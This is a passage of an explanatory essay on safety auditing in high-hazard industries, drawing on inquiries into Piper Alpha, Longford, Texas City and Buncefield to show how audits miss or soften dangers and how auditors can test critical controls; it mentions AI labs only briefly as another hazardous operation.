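# Safety audits in high-hazard industries and AI labs: how far they can reassure, and what independence requires

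## What a safety audit is and what it can vouch for

In a safety audit, people who do not run an organisation's safety arrangements systematically check whether those arrangements meet a stated standard. Oil refineries, chemical works, nuclear power stations and airlines commission such audits, and regulators and customers carry out their own. Auditors mostly examine the safety management system, meaning the policies, procedures, roles and records an organisation uses to manage its hazards.

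Audits matter most in high-hazard industries, where a single failure can kill many people. Companies that build the most capable AI systems have hazardous operations too. They train, test and run models that could help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks, or that could do damage while acting on their own with real tools. They also have to protect those models from theft.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. ERA, the European Union's railway agency, quotes an ISO note that auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. For safety audits in particular, Allford's *The process safety audit* quotes a definition from the European Process Safety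 Centre, an industry body, in which auditors compare a site with "defined standards and recognised good practice". Including good practice lets auditors criticise a plant that faithfully follows bad rules of its own. Allford complains that operators tend to check whether they do what they say they do, rather than what they should do.

### Inspections, monitoring, investigations and safety cases

A hypothetical example can show how an audit differs from related activities. A chemical plant has a steel vessel that holds flammable gas under pressure. A spring-loaded relief valve on top should open at 10 bar to let gas out before the vessel bursts.

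A technician who checks the valve for rust and leaks is doing an inspection, which covers the state of one piece of equipment on one day. A sensor that logs the pressure every second and sounds an alarm at 9 bar is continuous monitoring. If the vessel bursts, accident investigators work backwards from a known failure to its causes. Their search is easier than an auditor's, because an auditor does not know whether there is anything to find. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The plant's engineers would write one to argue that the vessel, the valve and the alarm together keep the risk of a burst acceptably low.

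An auditor examines whether the plant's arrangements for keeping its relief valves in working order meet the standard, using inspection reports, alarm logs and the safety case as evidence. In practice, these activities overlap. *Issues in the Assurance and Verification of Work Health and Safety Information* (Martinov-Bennie, O'Neill and colleagues, 2014) lists six kinds of safety audit from the earlier literature, and one of them, a specialist review of all plant and processes, would be hard to tell from a very thorough inspection. The list also contains a more useful distinction. A verification audit checks whether people follow the procedures, while a validation audit checks the design of the system, meaning whether the procedures would work if everyone followed them.

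### Who audits whom

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. A first-party audit is an internal audit, done by the organisation's own staff or by others on its behalf. A second-party audit is done by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer auditing a supplier. A third-party audit is done by an independent body, such as a certification company or a government regulator. First-party auditors may be called independent when they are independent only of the site they audit. When the European Process Safety Centre surveyed its members, over half of the companies that replied staffed their audit teams entirely with people from other sites of the same business.

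The usual description of who does what inside a company is the three lines model. It comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, which revised the model in July 2026. Mims (2026) summarises the three roles in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. The first line is management and operations, who are responsible for the risk and operate the controls day to day. At the invented plant, these are the shift operators, the maintenance crew and their managers. The second line is risk specialists who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. At the plant, this would be the process safety department, whose engineers set the testing interval for relief valves and follow up overdue tests. The third line is internal audit, whose staff examine the work of the other two. They make no operating decisions and report to the board,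 so that managers cannot quietly suppress criticism of their work.

Regulators and certifiers stand outside the three lines. Real organisations also don't always separate the lines as clearly as the model does. The IIA's *Statements of Position* accepts that a head of internal audit may take on second-line duties, provided that safeguards protect the audit function's independence. The safeguards matter because someone who sets a testing interval is badly placed to judge it later. The Chartered IIA's *Explained*, a guide to the 2020 version of the model, also allows inspection and investigation teams in the third line if internal audit can confirm that they are independent of management.

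### One audit from scope to closure

The plant's owner now asks for an audit. The owner and the audit team agree on the scope, meaning the places, activities and period the audit will cover. They choose pressure relief in the tank area over the past three years. The reactor building next door is outside the scope, so none of the report's findings will apply to it.

Next they set the criteria, the requirements that the auditors will compare with what they find. The company's standard requires a bench test of every relief valve every two years. It also requires a lock to hold open the isolation valve underneath, because closing that valve would cut the relief valve off from the vessel.

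The team then gathers evidence, which ISO limits to verifiable information relevant to the criteria. Auditors usually do this by reading documents, interviewing staff, and observing the plant and the work. In the survey that Allford describes, every company used all three methods except one, which left out interviews because of cultural difficulties. Leaving out a method can cause an auditor to miss a problem. In the example, the auditor would have recorded a pass for the relief valve from the paperwork alone, because its certificate, dated fourteen months ago, shows one. But a maintenance technician tells her in an interview that the crew swapped the valve last summer because it leaked, and when she climbs up to the vessel, she finds that the serial number on the valve does not match the certificate.

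She cannot do this for all 200 relief valves on the site. ISO already noted in the 2018 edition of its guidelines that auditors have limited time and must work from samples, and that how much confidence their conclusions deserve depends closely on how well they sample.

A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria, though from here on the word means a shortcoming. The auditor writes that the valve now on the vessel has no test certificate, and that the standard requires one less than two years old. She does not call the valve defective, because she does not know whether it is.

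The team presents its findings to the plant's managers in a closing meeting, then sends the owner a report with an overall conclusion. Readers often can't tell how much assurance that conclusion gives. Financial auditors have settled terms for this, which Martinov-Bennie and colleagues set out. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance has done enough work to state a positive conclusion, such as "the relief valves meet the standard". An auditor who gives limited assurance has accepted a greater risk of being wrong, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the valves fall short of the standard. Safety auditing has no such shared terms, so two readers can take very different levels of assurance from the same clean audit, meaning one that reports no serious finding.

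The last step is closure, when the plant declares that it has put a finding right. The maintenance crew takes the valve off and tests it, and it opens at 13 bar instead of 10. They fit a valve with a valid certificate. The plant may be tempted to close the finding at that point, before anyone has asked how a swap could go unrecorded or how many of the other 199 valves have the same history.

The plant's relief valve is also too small. Since the managers raised throughput three years ago, the valve can't let gas out fast enough, even when it works perfectly. The audit criteria cover test dates and locks but not the valve's size. If the certificate had matched the serial number and the lock had been in place, the auditor would have correctly reported full conformity.

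### Improving, assessing and demonstrating safety

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, distinguish three roles that safety work can have. "Ensurance" is making the system safer, for example by adding a second, different way to perform a safety function. "Assessment" is learning how safe the system is. "Assurance" is demonstrating safety, usually to people who take no part in ensurance or assessment and cannot check for themselves.

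One audit can serve all three. At the invented plant, the crew replaces a bad valve, the company learns that its records don't track its equipment, and the board gets a report to base its confidence on. Rae and Alexander acknowledge that work in one role can contribute to another. For example, an engineer trying to prove formally that a design meets its safety requirements may find a bug.

An activity can demonstrate safety without being able to reveal danger, but regulators, they argue, typically assume that it would have revealed any danger present. GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the lithium-ion batteries for the Boeing 787, CT-scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkled windings, and rejected fewer than 1% of them. After two batteries failed in January 2013, one of them catching fire, American investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too coarse to show either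 defect. The scans had worked as a demonstration of safety but were worthless for finding those defects, since batteries with and without them would have passed alike.

Rae and Alexander call this "probative blindness", meaning that a safety activity gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the simpler test of whether the activity changed what the organisation's decision-makers believed. That test seems too broad, because a competent audit of a safe plant would also change nobody's mind if the managers already believed the plant was safe. The better test is whether these auditors, using these methods, would have reported a problem if one had existed.

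Rae and Alexander argue that skilled people do work that fails this test because most such work has to investigate and reassure at the same time, and reassurance tends to take priority. Managers draw up schedules assuming that the analysts will find nothing. An odd result can always be explained by a fault in the plant or a fault in the test, and a faulty test is far less embarrassing. If success means a report without problems, people choose methods and interpret results in ways that favor one, and they can do so in good faith.

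This account rests on four case studies, which Rae and Alexander chose because they were well-documented disasters in which false beliefs about safety were central. They did not compare these with operations that had no accident, and they call their claims about causes "cautious hypotheses". The cases show that audits can fail in this way, and inquiries into other disasters have also found earlier audits wanting. But the four cases cannot show how often this happens in ordinary years.

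### Why high-hazard operations are hard to audit

In most fields an auditor can check a judgement against results. A bank, for example, finds out within a few years if its loans go bad. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year and its neighbour has a 1 in 100 chance. The first plant has about a 98% chance of getting through twenty years without an explosion, and the second has about an 82% chance. Since both are likely to avoid an explosion for that long, a clean twenty-year record does very little to show which plant is safer.

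People still treat a record without failures as evidence of safety. At the time of the 787's safety assessment, GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 lithium cells of similar design in service, and none had gone into the kind of thermal runaway that later caused the 787's two battery failures. The assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke below one in ten billion flight hours, but both failures happened within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours.

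Defects can also go unnoticed for years. Unlike a pump that has stopped, a relief valve that has stuck shut looks the same as a working one until the pressure rises. Suppose each valve has a 1 in 50 chance of sticking in any year and is tested every two years. A stuck valve then goes unnoticed for about a year on average, so at any moment roughly one valve in fifty is useless. On a site with 200 valves, that makes four, even if every test is up to date. Auditors are not naturally drawn to such faults. Allford cites an Australian government commission that said in 2001 that audit tools steer attention towards tangible hazards and away from slow, latent risks to health, and he sees the same weakness with the latent faults behind major accidents.

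Another mistake is to measure the wrong kind of safety. Worker injuries, such as falls, cuts and crushed fingers, are frequent enough to count, and a company can reduce them with handrails, gloves and training, but these measures don't keep a relief valve working. Major-accident risk, the risk of a fire, explosion or release that kills many people at once, depends on different equipment, different tasks and often different staff. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven people. Rae and Alexander recount that a ceremony on board that day had celebrated seven years without an injury serious enough to make anyone miss work.

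Injury counts can mislead even about deaths at work. Martinov-Bennie and colleagues describe a 1988 study of South African mines by Eisner and Leger. The mines' scores on a well-known safety rating scheme rose and reportable injuries fell, but the rate of fatal accidents did not really improve. One possible explanation is that the mines had become no safer and miners were under more pressure not to report injuries. The study is old and covers one industry in one country, but this explanation is plausible because a death is much harder to hide than a sprained wrist.

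The same two kinds of risk underlie a disagreement about how strict a safety audit has to be. Martinov-Bennie and colleagues suggest that safety audits may have more room than financial audits for error, and perhaps for less independent auditors, partly because a poor safety outcome "will not destroy an organisation overnight". That reason holds for sprains and falls but not for a vessel of flammable gas. An audit programme built around a company's injury rate gives people living next to such a vessel hardly any reason for confidence.

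## What disaster inquiries found about earlier audits

After a major accident, investigators can reread the old audit reports knowing what was wrong with the plant. Inquiries did this after four well-known explosions: at the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea (July 1988), Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia (September 1998), BP's Texas City refinery (March 2005) and the Buncefield fuel depot north of London (December 2005). The four accidents killed 184 people, 167 of them on Piper Alpha.

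All four sites had been audited, and the audits failed in three ways. Sometimes the auditors missed the danger. Sometimes they reported it, but managers didn't fix it. In other cases, the warning became milder at each level of management until it gave senior managers no reason to worry. Most of the sites had more than one of these failures.

### Audits that missed the danger

On the day of the Piper Alpha explosion, a maintenance crew had removed a relief valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The evening shift did not know this, and when the neighbouring pump stopped, they started the one without a valve. Gas escaped and exploded. A permit-to-work system, in which maintenance crews need a written permit for each job and operators check for open permits before restarting a machine, should have prevented this. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the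 public inquiry and reported in 1990, found that people on the platform regularly departed from the permit procedure. Occidental, the company that ran the platform, had safety staff who monitored the permits and auditors who examined the platform, yet its managers did not learn of the problem. They heard no complaints and took that to mean the system worked. A government inspector had also visited in the month before the disaster, but Cullen judged such inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

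On 25 September 1998, pumps that sent warm oil through part of the Longford gas plant stopped, and operators could not restart them. Cold liquid kept flowing, and a heat exchanger iced over. The cold made its steel brittle, and it ruptured when warm oil returned. The explosion killed two workers and seriously injured eight. According to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, it also disrupted an estimated 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses, and many people had no gas for 19 days. The state government set up a Royal Commission. In a mining industry conference paper summarising the commission's findings, Clarke (2000) notes that the operators had no training in this hazard and no current operating procedures.

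Esso had never done a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) of Gas Plant 1, where the exchanger stood. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant's drawings section by section and asks what would happen if each flow, pressure and temperature were higher or lower than the designers intended. An obvious question for the team is what happens if a heat exchanger gets far too cold. The Commission found that a lack of "adequate procedures for the identification of hazards" in Gas Plant 1 had contributed to the explosion, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1999), an outlet hostile to Esso. Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999) describes an internal report by Esso's parent company, which found that a detailed HAZOP might have identified the hazard.

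About six months before the Longford explosion, a team from Exxon assessed Esso's safety management system, the Operations Integrity Management System, and reported that people at Esso used it extensively and understood it well. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* reports that the commissioners instead found the system repetitive, circular and impenetrable, and concluded that important parts of it were either defective or never put into practice. Clarke also criticizes the system for having become an end in itself. An auditor can spend weeks checking such a system against its own documents without examining equipment such as the heat exchanger.

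At Buncefield, a critical control could appear to work in the records when it did not. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol. The level gauge stuck at 3:05 am, so none of the alarms that depended on it sounded. A separate high-level switch should then have shut off the flow, but it also failed to work. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after six. The explosion, early on a Sunday, injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

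The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* reports that a gauge had stuck 14 times between the end of August and the accident. The Authority consists of two British regulators, the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, which jointly enforce the country's major-accident rules. A switch at the site had a test lever that had to be put back and padlocked after each test. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to stop tampering, so they left it off, and the lever could drop into a position that disabled the switch. The switch was tested periodically, so an auditor could have found the test records in order even though the tests could leave the switch unable to work.

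The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that the accident might well not have happened if the site had really used the manual that head office had handed down. Independent auditors had examined the management systems, but they concentrated on whether a system was in place. They did not test how good the systems were and, in the regulators' words, "did not check whether they were being used or were effective".

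At BP's Texas City refinery, operators overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid overflowed into a drum that vented directly into the air, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. All 15 people who died were in or near temporary work trailers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007) states that liquid levels had been abnormally high in almost every start-up of the unit since 2000. BP had investigated none of those start-ups. Its own investigators later wrote that auditors had concentrated on documented systems rather than actual practices, and appeared to have ignored earlier incidents.

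The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker, reviewed all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP's process safety auditors had spent 60 to 70% of their time checking compliance in the field and had talked mostly with operators, maintenance workers, inspectors and technicians, so too much time in the office can't be the whole explanation.

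The panel also thought that BP's audits, which typically lasted one working week, were too short for a thorough look at a large refinery. Audit team members needed ten years' experience, but BP gave them no formal training in auditing. Nearly all of them came from elsewhere in BP, and the panel believed that they arrived with a settled view of "how things are done at BP". They mainly checked that legally required management systems existed, and did not seem to ask whether those systems delivered the safety performance BP wanted or how a refinery compared with the best in the industry.

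### Findings that managers left in place

Many other dangers at Texas City had been documented for years. In 2002 a new refinery manager found the infrastructure and equipment "in complete decline", and a follow-up study raised serious concerns about a major accident. In 2003 an external safety audit found inadequate training, many overdue actions and poor infrastructure. In 2004 internal auditors reported that many of the refinery's relief valves had lacked design calculations for nearly ten years. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk.

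The missing calculations were directly relevant to the accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board determined that the drum and the piping leading to it were too small for the liquid that reached them. By 2005, a legally required study of the tower's relief system was 13 years overdue. A review of whether the drum system was adequate, recorded as an action item after two serious incidents in 1994, was never completed.

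The board's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, called BP's response to its audits and studies "too little and too late". BP spent more on maintenance in 2004, but the investigators found that most of the increase went on environmental requirements and the aftermath of accidents and outages. Managers' efforts to improve safety focused mainly on reducing slips, trips, falls and vehicle accidents. Also in 2004, executives challenged the refineries to cut their budgets by a quarter.

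BP's other refineries also had problems that recurred across audits. US rules require a process safety audit at least every three years, so the Baker Panel could compare successive reports for each site. The reports repeatedly cited overdue inspection and testing of safety equipment.

| Refinery | Earlier audit | Later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Carson | 2002: 650 relief valves and 62 pressure vessels overdue | 2005: 134 relief valves and 166 pressure vessels overdue |
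| Cherry Point | 2002: 89 safety valves, 37 tanks and 81 vessels overdue; fire-water systems in two units untested | 2005: the same fire-water systems still untested |
| Texas City | 2001: a "large number" of relief systems, alarms, vessels and tanks overdue | 2004: relief valves, piping, vessels and tanks overdue |
| Toledo | 2001: 44 safety valves overdue | 2004: 54 safety valves overdue |
| Whiting | 2001: more than 10% of relief valves overdue | 2003: 100 relief valves and 534 alarm components overdue |

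Carson cut its backlog of overdue relief valve inspections by about four-fifths, while its backlog for pressure vessels more than doubled. The panel described a cycle in which BP found overdue items and made a concerted effort to clear them, but the backlog grew again because nobody had fixed what was making inspections late.

Refineries sometimes declared audit findings closed when they hadn't done the work. At Cherry Point, the 2005 auditors wrote that the site had closed the finding on fire-water systems "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance". The site had closed other findings because the inspection department promised to do certain tests and keep records of them, but the auditors could find no such records. The panel thought such closures probably happened because nobody independent of a refinery checked them until the next audit, about three years later.

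BP's internal auditors reviewed the company's safety audits for 2003, 2004 and 2005, and reported each time that business units were poor at tracking and completing actions. In one report they warned that sites were questioning the point of audits, since there was little consequence for leaving an action open. In mid-2005 the refining business had 2,378 open actions, almost a third of them overdue. The panel remarked that BP kept finding that it did not correct its deficiencies, and seemed unable to fix this. Among other things, it recommended that the board hire an independent monitor for at least five years.

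At Buncefield, an independent audit report in 2004 advised that the people overseeing contractors should be competent to do so, and that riskier work should require greater competence. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the site did little, if anything, in response. Total, the oil company that ran the site from day to day, evaluated its contractors on how they protected themselves at work rather than on their technical ability. One of those contractors fitted the high-level switch without its padlock.

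On Piper Alpha, the crew routinely switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual starting while divers were in the water, so that the pumps could not suck them in. An earlier company audit had recommended doing this only when divers were near the intakes. The practice did not change, and on the night of the explosion the pumps were on manual and nobody could reach them.

### Messages that lost their force on the way up

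Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University who studied the Longford accident, said outside the Royal Commission that the general manager's summary of a major safety audit had been "basically everything's OK at Longford". He thought this can happen without anyone lying, because people dislike passing on bad news and some of it drops out each time someone summarises a report from below. Allford cites another writer on process safety, who lists softening bad news for senior managers among the early signs that a company's safety culture is decaying.

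At BP, findings could be understated before they left the audit team. Priority 1 was for apparent breaches of the law or company standards, and Priority 2 was for less serious matters, including suggestions for improvement. The Baker Panel's technical consultants judged that auditors at Carson, Toledo and Whiting had classed several breaches as Priority 2. The panel took this as a possible sign that some team members lacked competence, experience or independence.

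More detail was then lost as information moved up the company. The full audit report went to the refinery's manager and safety staff. The vice-president responsible for health and safety across the refining and marketing business did not receive it, although her group coordinated the audits. The chief executive of that business apparently heard only that a site was in compliance or that certain things needed attention. By the time performance data reached his level, it no longer showed the refineries separately. Suppose four refineries have 5% of their inspections overdue and a fifth has 50%. The average is 14%, which suggests a modest problem everywhere rather than a severe one at a single refinery.

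The two American inquiries differ on how much BP's most senior people knew. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that executives in London and at least one member of the executive board had received the damaging audits and studies. The Baker Panel left open whether executive management had not received refinery-specific warnings or had received them and failed to respond effectively. Better reporting to executives would not have helped much unless the warnings had failed to reach them.

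Some directors hardly asked about safety. Buncefield's operator was a joint venture of Total and Chevron with a board but no employees. The board met twice a year and relied on the terminal manager to keep it informed about safety. A contractor wrote the site's safety report, and the board never scrutinised it. The regulators found parts of the report "aspirational", meaning they described the site as it was supposed to be.

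### When an audit counts as probatively blind

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people more confidence than is justified by what they learn from it about real problems. Their definition, which has three conditions, fits some of these failures but not all of them.

To qualify, a case must involve a specific activity carried out at a particular time. The HAZOP at Longford doesn't qualify, because nobody did it. Rae and Alexander treat absent activities as a separate problem, because work that never took place can't have reassured anyone.

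People must also have intended the activity to provide new information about safety, or believed that it did. An audit normally meets this condition, but a poster campaign about wearing gloves does not, because nobody expects to learn from it whether the plant is safe.

The last condition is that the activity doesn't change the decision-makers' beliefs about safety. The decision-makers are often not the people doing the work, so an analysis can leave engineers with serious doubts and still count as blind if those doubts don't reach the decision-makers. Rae and Alexander's example is the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. While it was in orbit, a team of engineers assessed how badly a piece of foam had damaged its wing during the launch. They were unsure of their answer, but their results reached the mission's managers with less of that uncertainty, and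 the managers took the analysis as confirmation that the damage was minor.

The definition distinguishes between otherwise similar cases among the four accidents. The Exxon team's assessment of Longford meets all three conditions, and so do the Buncefield audits, as far as the regulators describe them. The Texas City studies of 2002 to 2005 do not, because managers there came to believe that the refinery might kill someone. Rae and Alexander call this "neither blind nor safe", meaning that people learn of the danger but respond inadequately. BP's routine audits are harder to place because the same audit could be blind for some people but not others. A refinery manager who read the full report knew about the overdue valves, while an executive who heard only that certain things needed attention may have learned almost nothing.

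The condition about intent is also hard to apply. Rae and Alexander's cases include the audits of an Australian government programme that paid for home insulation in 2009, during which four installers died. For the first several months, auditors inspected less than 1% of the installations, and they were looking for fraud rather than unsafe work. By Rae and Alexander's own definition, that might be an activity never meant to reveal danger. The case is still useful to people who commission audits, because it shows that those who hear an audit has taken place may not know what the auditors were looking for.

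### What investigators expect of an audit

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, studied a wider set of cases, 44 reports on major accidents, to learn what investigators mean when they call an audit poor. They collected counterfactual statements, in which investigators describe something that did not happen but could have. A made-up example is "had the auditors watched a start-up, they would have seen that operators ignored the procedure". Each such statement implies how an audit ought to work and how the real one fell short.

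The researchers identified nine such failures and sorted them into four groups. In one group, which concerns understanding, auditors found a threat but misjudged how much it mattered, so their readers didn't grasp its importance either. Another group concerns timely action. The organisation already knew about a problem, but its audits did too little as the problem got worse. A third concerns managing issues effectively, which suffered when people were confused about an audit's purpose and scope.

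The remaining group involves problems of focus. Some audits paid too little attention to critical hazards or put paperwork ahead of operations. Others were "failing silently", missing the threat while praising the site's performance. At Longford, for example, assessors commended a management system in which a Royal Commission later found major gaps. Silent failure is probably the most dangerous result for someone relying on an audit because a favorable report, unlike a late or confusing one, gives them no reason to ask questions.

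The four groups match the accidents described above quite well, but the match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Rae is an author of both this study and the work on probative blindness, and both draw on official accident reports. Hutchinson and colleagues also relied on investigators' descriptions of audit failures and did not examine the audits themselves. Investigators can share a professional habit of finding fault with paperwork. Showing that these nine failures make an accident more likely would require a comparison with audits of plants that had no accident.

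### Hindsight and the missing comparison group

Because investigators know what happened later, the missing relief-valve calculations at Texas City stand out to them from everything else in the 2004 audits. A manager reading those audits at the time saw the missing calculations alongside overdue tests on alarms, pumps, piping, vessels and tanks, and nothing marked which item would matter most within a year. Rae and Alexander warn that what looks obvious after an accident may not have been knowable before it. They distrust witnesses' memories for the same reason. Statements such as "I should have known" and "I could not have known" reflect the witness's state of mind after the accident more than before it.

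People who give evidence to inquiries also have interests to protect. Hopkins (2003) found that the parties at the Longford Commission chose which causes to emphasise according to self-interest, accident prevention or legal liability. Esso repeatedly tried to blame its workers, particularly the control panel operator, but the commissioner rejected this. The Baker Panel had its own leanings. BP set it up and paid for it, and BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with the company's senior managers, which might have made the panel lenient. But it had a mandate to recommend improvements, and it chose to write mainly about deficiencies rather than about what BP did well.

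A more serious problem is that inquiries look only at places where something went wrong. Suppose 100 audited plants each have a fault that will cause an explosion unless someone repairs it. Auditors find 90 of these faults, managers repair them, and the other ten plants explode. All ten inquiries will report that an audit missed the fault. Because nobody holds an inquiry into the 90 repaired plants, investigators will see a failed audit in every case they examine, even though auditors missed only one fault in ten.

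Numbers are rare in this literature. Rae and Alexander cite an estimate that in about 20% of accidents, people failed to identify a hazard that their safety work could reasonably have been expected to find. Because this is a share of accidents, it doesn't show how often audits miss hazards. It also depends on someone's judgment, made after the accident, of what was reasonable to expect.

BP's other refineries offer a partial comparison with Texas City. All five of the company's U.S. refineries had repeat findings and what the Baker Panel called material deficiencies in process safety, but only Texas City had a disaster on that scale. Even Cherry Point, where the panel found a very positive, open and trusting relationship between managers and workers, had left old findings uncorrected. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007) told its own sites that it and its contractors had faced safety conditions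 similar to those before the Texas City explosion. Repeat findings are therefore a poor way to predict which plant will explode next. Catastrophes are rare even at badly run plants, so most plants with relief valves overdue for checks will get through any given year, though the uncorrected problems can still cause harm.

Some of the evidence withstands these objections. The 2002 audit at Carson and the 2004 audit at Texas City were written before the accident, so hindsight could not have influenced them. Hindsight may have affected which documents the inquiries quoted, but the comparison of successive audits covers all five refineries. It shows that BP's auditors kept reporting the same problem and that BP kept failing to fix it, whether or not this caused the explosion.

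The panel's consultants also tested BP's auditing in a way that didn't depend on an accident. In 2006, after 15 deaths and with outsiders watching closely, they reviewed the other four refineries. At Whiting and Toledo they found several problems whose causes, they believed, had already existed at the last BP audit, though BP's auditors hadn't reported them. In March they found an imminent hazard at Whiting, where pressure had built up between relief valves and the rupture disks beneath them. These disks are thin plates that burst when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, and pressure on the valve side can keep them from bursting when they should. BP alerted all its refineries, but in June the consultants found that Texas City had missed a directly related fault, and in November state inspectors alleged that several disks in another part of Whiting had similar problems.

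Inquiries show that regular audits by experienced people from outside the site don't guarantee that an operation is safe, since Longford and Texas City both had them. They also show that more audits are sometimes the wrong response. A HAZOP of Gas Plant 1 at Longford might have revealed something Esso didn't know. But at Texas City, the 2005 safety plan already listed the danger of a death within 18 months, and another audit would mostly have added to the list of overdue actions. Inquiries can't show how often audits fail, or whether a company would be safer with fewer of them.

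## Choosing what to audit

Auditors at Buncefield and Texas City mostly checked whether management systems were in place, which they could have done perfectly without learning that a switch didn't work or that a drum was too small. Whoever sets an audit's scope should therefore be able to name a serious problem that the auditors would find if it existed. For example, they could ask auditors to find out whether the high-level switch on each petrol tank would stop the flow, instead of asking for a general review of the site's compliance with its safety management system.

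### From catastrophes to critical controls

A scope that specific comes from starting with the catastrophes the operation must prevent and working backwards to their causes. At the invented chemical plant, one catastrophe would be the vessel that holds flammable gas bursting. This could happen in at least three ways. Too much gas could flow in and raise the pressure, a fire underneath could heat the vessel, or corrosion could thin the steel until it splits at ordinary pressure.

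The next step is to list the critical controls against each of these, meaning the devices, procedures and tasks whose failure would greatly raise the chance of a catastrophe. If too much gas flows in, an alarm sounds at 9 bar so that an operator can shut off the feed, and the relief valve opens at 10 bar. In a fire, water sprays cool the steel and the relief valve lets gas out. The plant's only control against corrosion is regular measurement of the wall's thickness, because the relief valve stays shut at ordinary pressure. An auditor can use this list to decide where to look. The thickness measurements deserve close attention because no other control protects against corrosion, and the relief valve does because the plant relies on it against both fire and excess gas.

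Allford notes that British regulators, in their report on Buncefield, gave auditing a lower priority than making sure people throughout an organisation clearly understand its major-accident risks and the equipment and systems that control them. If a plant's managers can't produce a list of critical controls, the auditors should report that before they spend days checking certificates.

The list also protects the auditors' time. In the European Process Safety Centre's survey, two thirds of the companies audited process safety as part of a general audit of safety, health and environment. Combining the subjects means fewer audits for the site, but auditors who know them all well are hard to find. The easier subjects can then crowd out the important ones. In interviews for Le Coze and Dupré's *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of safety audits?* (2012), process safety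 staff at French industrial sites, mainly in the chemical industry, said that auditors seemed more interested in whether people used the pedestrian crossings than in whether a process sensor worked.

### One control, three questions

For each critical control, an auditor should find out whether it exists on paper, whether people use it, and whether it works. The plant's 9-bar alarm control, for example, includes the sensor, the alarm in the control room, and an operator who has to shut off the feed before the pressure reaches 10 bar.

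The auditor checks whether the control exists on paper by looking for the alarm's setting in the plant's register, a written instruction for the operator, a testing schedule and the name of the person responsible. She finds all of them. These documents are useful because without a recorded setting, nobody could tell whether an alarm that sounds at 9.5 bar is faulty. But they may not match anything in the plant. BSI, a British standards and certification body, describes a site where a binder held six consecutive weeks of signatures for a safety check. The equipment's tag showed that it had last been flushed 11 weeks earlier, and the water that came out was rust-coloured.

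A document may also exist for reasons that have little to do with the hazard. In *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) describe "enabling devices", documents that clear an obstacle to work, such as a contractual requirement, and point out that these can lose their connection with the actual risk. At the invented plant, an engineer might have written the alarm instruction to satisfy a customer and never shown it to the operators.

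The auditor goes to the control room to find out whether people use the control. She checks that the alarm is switched on, asks operators what they do when it sounds, and reads the computer's logs. The alarm sounded twelve times last year, and operators acknowledged it within thirty seconds every time. Acknowledging an alarm only silences it, so she also compares the alarm log with the log of valve movements. She finds that operators shut off the feed nine times. The other three times they waited, because the pressure usually falls by itself.

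Even twelve out of twelve would not have shown that the control works. If the sensor reads 1 bar too low, an alarm set for 9 bar sounds when the real pressure is 10 bar. So the auditor asks a technician to apply a known pressure to the sensor, and she watches the alarm sound at 9 bar and the feed valve close fully. She then times a drill, in which the operator takes six minutes to notice the alarm, confirm the reading with a colleague outside and shut off the feed.

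Before the managers raised throughput three years ago, the pressure could rise by at most 0.1 bar a minute. The operator had at least ten minutes between 9 and 10 bar, so a six-minute response was fast enough. The pressure can now rise by 0.25 bar a minute, which leaves only four minutes. Every component passes its test, but the control fails when the pressure rises fast, which is the case the plant needs it for. Last year's twelve alarms didn't reveal this because the pressure rose slowly each time. Moving the alarm to 8 bar would give the operator eight minutes.

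Suppose the plant does that and the next drill succeeds. The auditor can then say that the control works, but only for this operator, on this day, against this threat. A lone operator on the night shift may have thirty other alarms to deal with, so the auditor has to decide how many shifts and alarms to sample. Shutting off the feed also does nothing about a fire under the vessel, so a control that works against one cause of a burst may be useless against another.

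The auditor should ask all three questions even if the answer to one of them is no. For example, an experienced operator may habitually reduce the feed at 8.5 bar without this being documented. That control is in use and works, but an auditor who reads only documents will miss it, and the plant will lose it when the operator retires.

Checking controls one at a time has a weakness too, because it can miss dangerous combinations of faults. In a 2006 paper discussed by Le Coze and Dupré, Dalzell and Hopkins thought it easy to set a limit on a plant's throughput but harder to say when several faults in apparently unrelated critical systems become intolerable together. In their experience, managers tended to ask whether they could get by without something. An auditor can look for overlapping faults by comparing outage records. If the plant ran for a week with the alarm switched off while the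 relief valve was overdue for its test, she should ask who knew about both and who could have stopped the plant.

### What audits ask people to fix

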